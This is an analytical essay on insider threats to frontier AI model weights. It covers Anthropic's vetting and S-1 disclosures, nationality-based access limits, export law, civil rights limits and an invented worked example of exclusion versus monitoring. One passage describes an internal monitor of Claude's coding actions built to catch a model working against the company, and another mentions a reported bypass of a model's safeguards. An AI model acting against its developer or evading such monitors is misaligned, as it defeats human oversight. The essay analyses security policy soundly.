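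An unnoticed exception matters more as companies keep stronger models to themselves. The August report disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Competitors can't distill Model 2 because they can't query it, so they would have to break in or find an insider to get it.

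### Checking applicants and watching staff

Outside vendors vetted the 50,000 contractors. Anthropic found that many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped even the less capable would-be weapon makers it plans for. It wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Presumably a spy could have got one too.

Anthropic tells its own job applicants that they must provide a government identification number so it can verify their identity and right to work. This check should expose an invented identity, but it is less effective against someone who uses a real person's details, as North Korean workers have done to get remote jobs at American technology companies. An employer can make this harder by meeting a new hire in person, comparing their face with their identity document, and handing them their laptop instead of mailing it.

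Anthropic also plans, to some extent, for genuine employees who later come under pressure. Its list of ways an attacker might steal the weights includes coercing employees and planting surveillance devices in its offices. But if a government coerces an employee, that employee is a state-compromised insider, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop such insiders under ASL-3.

Anthropic also monitors its servers and staff computers to catch hackers and malicious insiders. It sets decoys, such as fake files that no one has a legitimate reason to open. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, just above the 5% that RAND recommends for a company at SL3.

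A separate system monitors what Claude does when employees use it to write code. In February 2026 it covered more than 90% of employees and checked at least a tenth of Claude's code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Software filtered out common false alarms and summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and around 20 full transcripts. The system is designed to detect a model working against the company. It might also catch an employee who told Claude to gather files for a theft, but Anthropic tested it mainly on simulated attacks by models, and it detected more than 90% of those. The results don't show how well it would recognize a dishonest person giving plausible instructions.

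### What a prospectus adds

Before it began selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An S-1 carries legal liability, whereas a safety policy is largely a promise that a company makes to itself and can rewrite, as Anthropic did in May 2025. US law lets buyers of the shares sue if the S-1 contained a false statement about something important or left out a fact they needed to avoid being misled. An honest mistake is generally not a defense for the company. The State of AI, a news site, argues that this sets the filing apart from Anthropic's earlier warnings about AI, which had done it little harm and helped its brand.

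Liability also gives companies a reason to list every risk their lawyers can think of, because an investor who was warned has a weaker case. A company can therefore tell investors that an applicant might use a false identity, or that a government might pressure its staff, without having caught anyone doing either. Such a warning shows that the company considers the risk worth mentioning, but gives little indication of how likely it is.

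Companies take a legal risk if they describe something as a possibility when they know it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on that ground. The shareholders alleged that Alphabet kept describing security failures as only a risk after it had found one in its social network, Google+. If Anthropic knew that someone had stolen its weights and told investors only that a theft might occur, it would risk a similar lawsuit.

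*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and covers the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic also told investors that its models might advance too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes the filing's warnings about China, which include cyber threats and the possibility that Washington will restrict the company's dealings with Chinese customers.

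Anthropic's most informative disclosure about theft is that it delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection of the weights (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). It told investors that safety measures like this might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

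This disclosure is better evidence than a general warning because it describes a past event, and a false account could lead to a lawsuit. It also counts against Aschenbrenner's view that competition stops companies from accepting delays for the sake of security. A month is about 8% of a year, close to the 10% slowdown he thought could make a company fall behind. But Anthropic accepted the delay for only one model, and a permanent slowdown would set it back more. The disclosure also suggests that the company thought its existing protection wasn't good enough for the new model.

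Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as an attempt to look like a normal company by playing down both the dangers and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He considers most of any S-1 repetitive boilerplate but thinks the important parts deserve attention. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone but investors. That is a serious limitation for theft, because most of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people who own no shares.

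### What institutional investors have asked for

Large investors have mostly asked AI companies for good governance in general. In 2023 Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published a document asking companies that develop or use AI for accountable boards, transparency and sound risk management. Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, filed shareholder proposals at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta asking for reports on AI-generated misinformation. Neither investor asked for two-person approval or a limit on how many employees can copy model weights.

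A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies has to make requests that suit most of them, and few of its staff could evaluate a limit on outgoing data. SEC rules have also long allowed companies to reject shareholder proposals that try to micromanage ordinary business, which pushes investors toward general language. Some investors may have asked for more in private. Until November 2026 Anthropic had only private investors, and Aschenbrenner, whose fund owns a large stake, could have made detailed demands without outsiders knowing.

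Anthropic's new shareholders can't force changes to its security with a vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A security proposal the co-founders opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. Amazon, Google and other business partners would have little effect on the result, because the shares reserved mainly for such partners carry no votes except where the law requires them.

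Shareholders can still ask specific questions, such as how many people can request access to the weights and whether a simulated theft by an employee has recently succeeded.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power to get those answers. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they generally elect and remove a majority of the board. They can also demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports, but The Next Web reported that they had not asked for one as of August 2026.

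## Should access depend on nationality?

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers rather than trying to sort them by nationality, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

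The order had little to do with theft. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. An American can use such a method as easily as a foreigner can. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint that the company's response had damaged the government's trust. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration to withdraw the order, arguing that it took away a good defensive tool while China's models were only months behind (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

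A rule limited to staff would be much easier to apply, because employers already have to check each person's right to work. The trouble in June therefore doesn't settle whether an AI company should deny foreign nationals, especially Chinese citizens, access to its weights and training methods.

### Why a passport might matter

A government can pressure its own citizens in ways it can't pressure most Americans. Its officers can visit an engineer's parents, delay a passport or threaten a family business, and then have a relative call the engineer first. The engineer may have no wish to help and no interest in money.

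Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, made this case to a House committee in April. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) points to Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. He argues that the law leaves Chinese researchers in the US "little choice but to comply". Citing an investigation of espionage at Stanford University, he adds that Chinese spies put immense pressure on Chinese nationals doing research abroad.

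Other considerations strengthen his case. An American employer can confirm that an applicant studied in Beijing but can't see Chinese police or military records, so its background checks are weakest for the applicants who may pose the most risk. A foreign national who comes under suspicion can also go home, where American courts can't reach them. The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. If a single training method is worth billions of dollars, a company might reasonably accept some unfairness to protect it.

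Former officials agree that the threat is serious. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026, H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He said the focus on terrorism after 2001 drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to embed spies in American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said Chinese intelligence would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) also notes that the White House has told agencies to help protect American AI but has set up no counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research. The former officials wanted intelligence agencies to put more resources into protecting AI companies, and the article quotes no one calling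 for limits by nationality.

Two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, want nationality-based limits on access to the US government's national laboratories. IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026) reports that they have introduced a bill, the GATE Act, and that Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits to the laboratories in the 2025 fiscal year. The figure indicates how much access a restriction would affect, but not how many visitors took anything.

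In a March 2026 interview cited by Mahmood, Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, also named insider threats at AI companies and tampering with training data among the concerns holding up some military uses of AI. Michael wrote the memo that justified the department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge found that the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government still relied on was "trust", which officials said they had lost because of the company's hostile comments in the press. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also records that the department's security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A month after the ruling, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation as reasonable, according to Wilczynski,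 Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Pressure follows family, and the law follows citizenship

Mahmood's argument combines legal pressure with pressure through family, but these affect different people. Article 7 applies to Chinese citizens. China doesn't recognize dual nationality, so an engineer who becomes an American generally loses Chinese citizenship and the legal duty with it. But if her parents still live in Shanghai, an intelligence officer can still pressure her through them. A Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California still has the legal duty but has much less to fear.

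Family is the more serious of the two problems. Beijing can enforce Article 7 in San Francisco only through something it controls, such as a relative, a bank account or the employee's next trip home. Intelligence services also pressured people long before China passed the law in 2017. A rule based on passports therefore covers many people China can't easily pressure, and leaves out naturalized Americans it can.

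Mahmood's main example gives his argument little support. He told the committee that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had sparked Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, but the judge who later overturned Ding's espionage convictions wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties. Ding is an example of an employee who wanted to get rich, a motive that American employees can also have.

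Mahmood also says an AI company's secrets are only as secure as its least trustworthy researcher, but that is true only if the company doesn't compartmentalize its research.

### How many people a restriction would affect

No frontier AI company publishes a breakdown of its staff by citizenship. People most often quote a figure from a 2022 tracker by MacroPolo, a think tank. Mahmood cites it to say that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American companies and research institutions took their first degree in China.

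The share of Chinese citizens at a company like OpenAI could be well below 38%. The tracker counted researchers with papers at a leading AI conference, so it includes university professors and leaves out most of the engineers who run data centers. It is also four years old, and it records where people studied, not their citizenship. Mahmood says the "vast majority" are probably Chinese nationals but gives no count, and some will have become permanent residents or Americans since they graduated. Still, the tracker leaves little doubt that American AI research depends heavily on people from China.

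A company that excluded these people would lose their work and its control over what they know. An engineer who has spent three years on training methods still knows them after leaving. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, and Chinese companies already recruit from American ones. If a company dismissed several hundred Chinese researchers to prevent leaks, they would all enter the job market at once, some of them angry, with fresh knowledge of its methods.

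The US has made this mistake before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the government took away his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist. It kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led its missile program.

A company could do less damage by keeping its Chinese staff and barring them only from the weights, which few researchers need to copy. Barring them from training methods would be much harder, since many of them were hired to develop those methods. In a podcast summary, Horowitz's firm instead cited the large number of Chinese employees at these companies as a reason to call secrecy a delusion.

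### What the China Initiative produced

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was the largest recent American effort to find Chinese economic spies. It targeted trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage.

In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the program, with about 150 defendants. Only a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers both offenses in Ding's case. Many of the others accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or jobs on grant forms. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. That share understates the program's success, because some defendants were hackers in China whom American courts could not reach.

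The program did catch spies. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, courted an engineer at GE Aviation by inviting him to give a talk in Nanjing, then asked him for increasingly sensitive material. The FBI lured Xu to Belgium, and a jury convicted him in 2021. Investigators caught Xu by tracking his contact with one employee, whose cooperation they needed, and they didn't have to treat GE's other Chinese engineers as suspects.

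The cases against academics went much worse. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, over his links to China, and dropped the case in January 2022 after concluding that they couldn't prove it. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after his first trial ended without a verdict. Hu had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. Chen was an American citizen and Hu a Canadian one, so an effort that began in response to the Chinese government's conduct had spread to people who weren't Chinese nationals.

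When the department ended the program, its head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said it had created a harmful perception that prosecutors held people with ties to China to a different standard. He said he had found no evidence of bias in the decisions themselves. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, raised the same history at a hearing on June 25, 2026, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). Legis1 quotes him as saying that Asian Americans had repeatedly been "treated as suspects in their own country" when tensions with China rose.

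This evidence doesn't measure how many spies work at AI companies. Grant forms are a poor guide to theft, and a company's access restrictions don't carry the threat of prison. But the Initiative is a fair warning about false accusations and about how hard it is to keep a policy on nationality from becoming one on ancestry.

### Two employees at Twitter

Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter employees is a clearer example of state-directed insiders at an American technology company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* (2019), Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded two employees in 2014 and 2015 to look up private information about users who had criticized the Saudi government. The information included email addresses, phone numbers, internet addresses and dates of birth, which could help someone identify and find a critic.

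One of the two, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi citizen, and the other, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American. The complaint alleged that Abouammo received cash and a luxury watch. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, along with other charges, and acquitted him on five counts of wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Alzabarah has not stood trial, so the accusations against him remain unproven.

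If Twitter had barred foreign nationals from user data, it would have stopped Alzabarah but not Abouammo, who was American. The Saudi officials would still have had a source, and without Alzabarah they would have had more reason to recruit another American with a gift such as a watch.

Alzabarah's departure does support one argument for a restriction, which is that a foreign national may be no more likely to steal but find it easier to escape. When Twitter's managers confronted him about the lookups, he allegedly asked the go-between for help and left the country the next day, resigning by email on the way. The FBI arrested Abouammo in Seattle, where he lived.

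Neither man needed to read users' private details for his job, so a rule of least privilege, which gives employees only the access their work requires, would have kept both out of the records regardless of nationality. This rule is harder to apply to AI research than to a customer database, because the person who wants to steal a training method may be the person assigned to improve it.

### When a conversation counts as an export

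US export law can restrict what a company shows its own staff. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Showing a foreign colleague a controlled design on a screen or explaining it aloud can be enough.

To find out whether it needs a license, a company first checks whether the technology is on the control list. It then checks whether the colleague is a "foreign person", which excludes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. If so, it takes the country of the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency and checks whether it would need a license to send the technology to that country.

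Suppose an engineer grew up in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen. Export rules treat a conversation with her in San Francisco about controlled technology as an export to Canada, even if her parents never left Shanghai. If she became an American permanent resident, the conversation wouldn't be an export at all. Export law was designed to control where technology goes, and it is a poor guide to who might come under pressure.

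It also covers only part of an AI company's work. Some technology for designing and making chips is on the control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, but in May the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Neither that rule nor the June 2026 order covered training methods. Anything a company publishes, including weights that anyone may download, generally falls outside the regulations, though other rules still restrict dealings with blacklisted organizations and China's military.

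The June order was therefore a significant change. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and advises companies to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach such a model, including through internal tools that send it requests automatically. For example, an employee might use Mythos 5 through a coding assistant without choosing the model. A company that has identified these routes of access could obey a future order without switching everything off.

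### What an employer may not do

A company that decides on its own to exclude foreign nationals runs into several civil rights laws. The main ones protect different people:

- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, in hiring and in the conditions of a job. The Supreme Court decided in 1973 that it doesn't forbid every preference for American citizens, but such a preference is still illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.
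- The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. It doesn't give this protection to people on temporary work visas.
- Section 1981, a civil rights law from just after the Civil War, protects the right to make contracts, including employment contracts. Courts have disagreed about how far it covers citizenship. The federal appeals court for California applied it to hiring in 2024, when it let an American sue Meta for allegedly preferring visa holders, and the same reasoning can protect foreigners.

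A rule against Chinese citizens alone would be harder to defend than a rule against all foreign nationals, because it singles out one country and looks much more like discrimination by national origin. Keeping an employee but barring her from important projects doesn't avoid the problem, since access to good work is one of the conditions of a job.

The rules are different when the government requires the restriction. The immigration law allows discrimination by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII has an exception for jobs with national security requirements set by a statute or executive order. Anthropic could cut off its foreign staff in June because the government ordered it to. If it had done so on its own initiative, those employees might have had a legal claim.

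Companies can also face discrimination claims if they apply export law too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that its export checks discriminated against some noncitizens. GM had demanded foreign passports from permanent residents, to whom the export restrictions didn't apply. Enforcement varies with the administration. The department sued SpaceX the same year for allegedly turning away refugees and people with asylum on export grounds, then dropped the case in 2025.

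### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI company has 4,000 staff, including 1,200 foreign nationals. Suppose also that three of the staff, two foreign nationals and one American, are state-directed insiders. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

In this company, 2 of the 1,200 foreign nationals are spies, compared with 1 of the 2,800 Americans. A foreign national is therefore nearly five times as likely to be a spy, so nationality carries some information. But if the company excludes all foreign nationals, it stops two spies, misses one, and removes 1,198 innocent people, or 599 for each spy it stops.

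Now suppose the company keeps everyone and uses monitoring that catches two of the three spies, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It wrongly flags about 40 of the 3,997 innocent staff, so investigators have about 42 people to look at, two of whom are spies. The monitoring does as well as the exclusion, and innocent employees who are flagged have to explain a download instead of losing their jobs.

The result depends on the assumptions. A foreign intelligence service that learns of the exclusion can recruit Americans instead. If it replaces both of the spies it lost, the company has excluded 1,198 innocent people and still has three spies. Monitoring could also be much less effective than assumed, since a trained spy who copies a little each day might have only a 10% chance of getting caught.

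| Policy | Spies stopped or caught, on average | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude all foreign nationals | 2 of 3 | 1,198 excluded |
| Exclude them, and the foreign state recruits two Americans instead | 0 of 3 | 1,198 excluded |
| Good monitoring of everyone | 2 of 3 | About 40 flagged |
| Weak monitoring of everyone | 0.3 of 3 | About 40 flagged |
| Exclusion and good monitoring together | 2.7 of 3 | 1,198 excluded, about 28 flagged |

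Whether exclusion or monitoring stops more spies depends on *p*, the chance that the foreign state replaces an excluded spy with an American, and *d*, the chance that monitoring catches any given spy. On average, exclusion stops 2 × (1 − *p*) spies and monitoring catches 3 × *d*. If the state never replaces an excluded spy, monitoring has to catch two-thirds of spies to match exclusion. If it replaces half of them, monitoring has to catch only a third. With the weak monitoring in the table, exclusion stops more spies unless the state replaces at least 85% of those excluded.

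Someone who thinks that monitoring hardly works, and that Americans are hard for foreign governments to recruit, has a coherent reason to prefer excluding foreign nationals. The Twitter case is evidence that Americans can be recruited, though it's only one case. Google's failure to notice Ding's uploads for 18 months gives some support to the belief that monitoring hardly works, but Google had recorded the uploads and could have found them by searching.

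The example overstates the case for monitoring in two ways. First, monitoring may catch a spy only after some files have been stolen, whereas exclusion keeps the spy from reaching them. Second, the 1% false-alarm rate is for a single round of checks. If the company repeated the checks every month at the same rate, and the false alarms fell at random, it would flag about 450 innocent people at least once in a year. Investigators who see that many false alarms start to dismiss alarms quickly.

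It also leaves out the option of giving fewer people access. RAND suggested that no more than about 100 people should be able to run their own code on a model's weights. If the company chose 100 of its 4,000 staff at random, the chance of including any of the three spies would be about 7%. The real chance would be higher, because a spy would try to get one of those jobs. Even so, limiting access to 100 people would probably protect the weights better than excluding 1,200 people, and it would treat everyone alike. It would protect training methods much less, because hundreds of researchers may need to know them.

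### Vetting without a ban

People who take the Chinese threat seriously often do not call for a ban. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) favors vetting based on individual risk, so that American companies can keep recruiting the world's best researchers. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told the House Intelligence Committee that protection against insiders should look at privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity. His *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* calls for the government to help companies with vetting and investigations while protecting civil liberties. Mahmood's own proposals for the companies would apply to staff of every nationality, and include minimum security standards, protection for whistleblowers and simulated attacks led by the National Security Agency.

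Feith's criteria would have worked well against Ding, who hid a job in China and then his own company there. They would also cover an American with secret debts to a foreign businessman. A company can ask everyone with access to the most sensitive work about outside jobs, foreign funding and contacts with foreign officials, and check the answers again each year. Questions about relatives abroad are more delicate, because they affect immigrants most and could become a nationality test in practice. Such questions are easier to justify for the few dozen people who can copy the weights than for the whole staff.

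If Congress required a security clearance for work on frontier models, it would exclude most foreign researchers, even if the law didn't mention nationality. Aschenbrenner and others have proposed clearances for AI researchers, but the US government gives clearances only to citizens, apart from rare exceptions for limited access. Lawmakers who want government vetting without excluding most foreign researchers would have to create a separate check that foreign nationals can pass.

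Any vetting also depends on employees being willing to report approaches from foreign governments. If Chinese security officers visit a researcher's parents, she may be the first person at the company to know that it is a target. If she expects to lose her access for reporting the visit, she has a strong reason to keep quiet, which would give the officers a secret to hold over her. The company could promise its staff in writing that nobody will lose a job or a promotion for reporting an approach, and give them a contact who can bring in the FBI.
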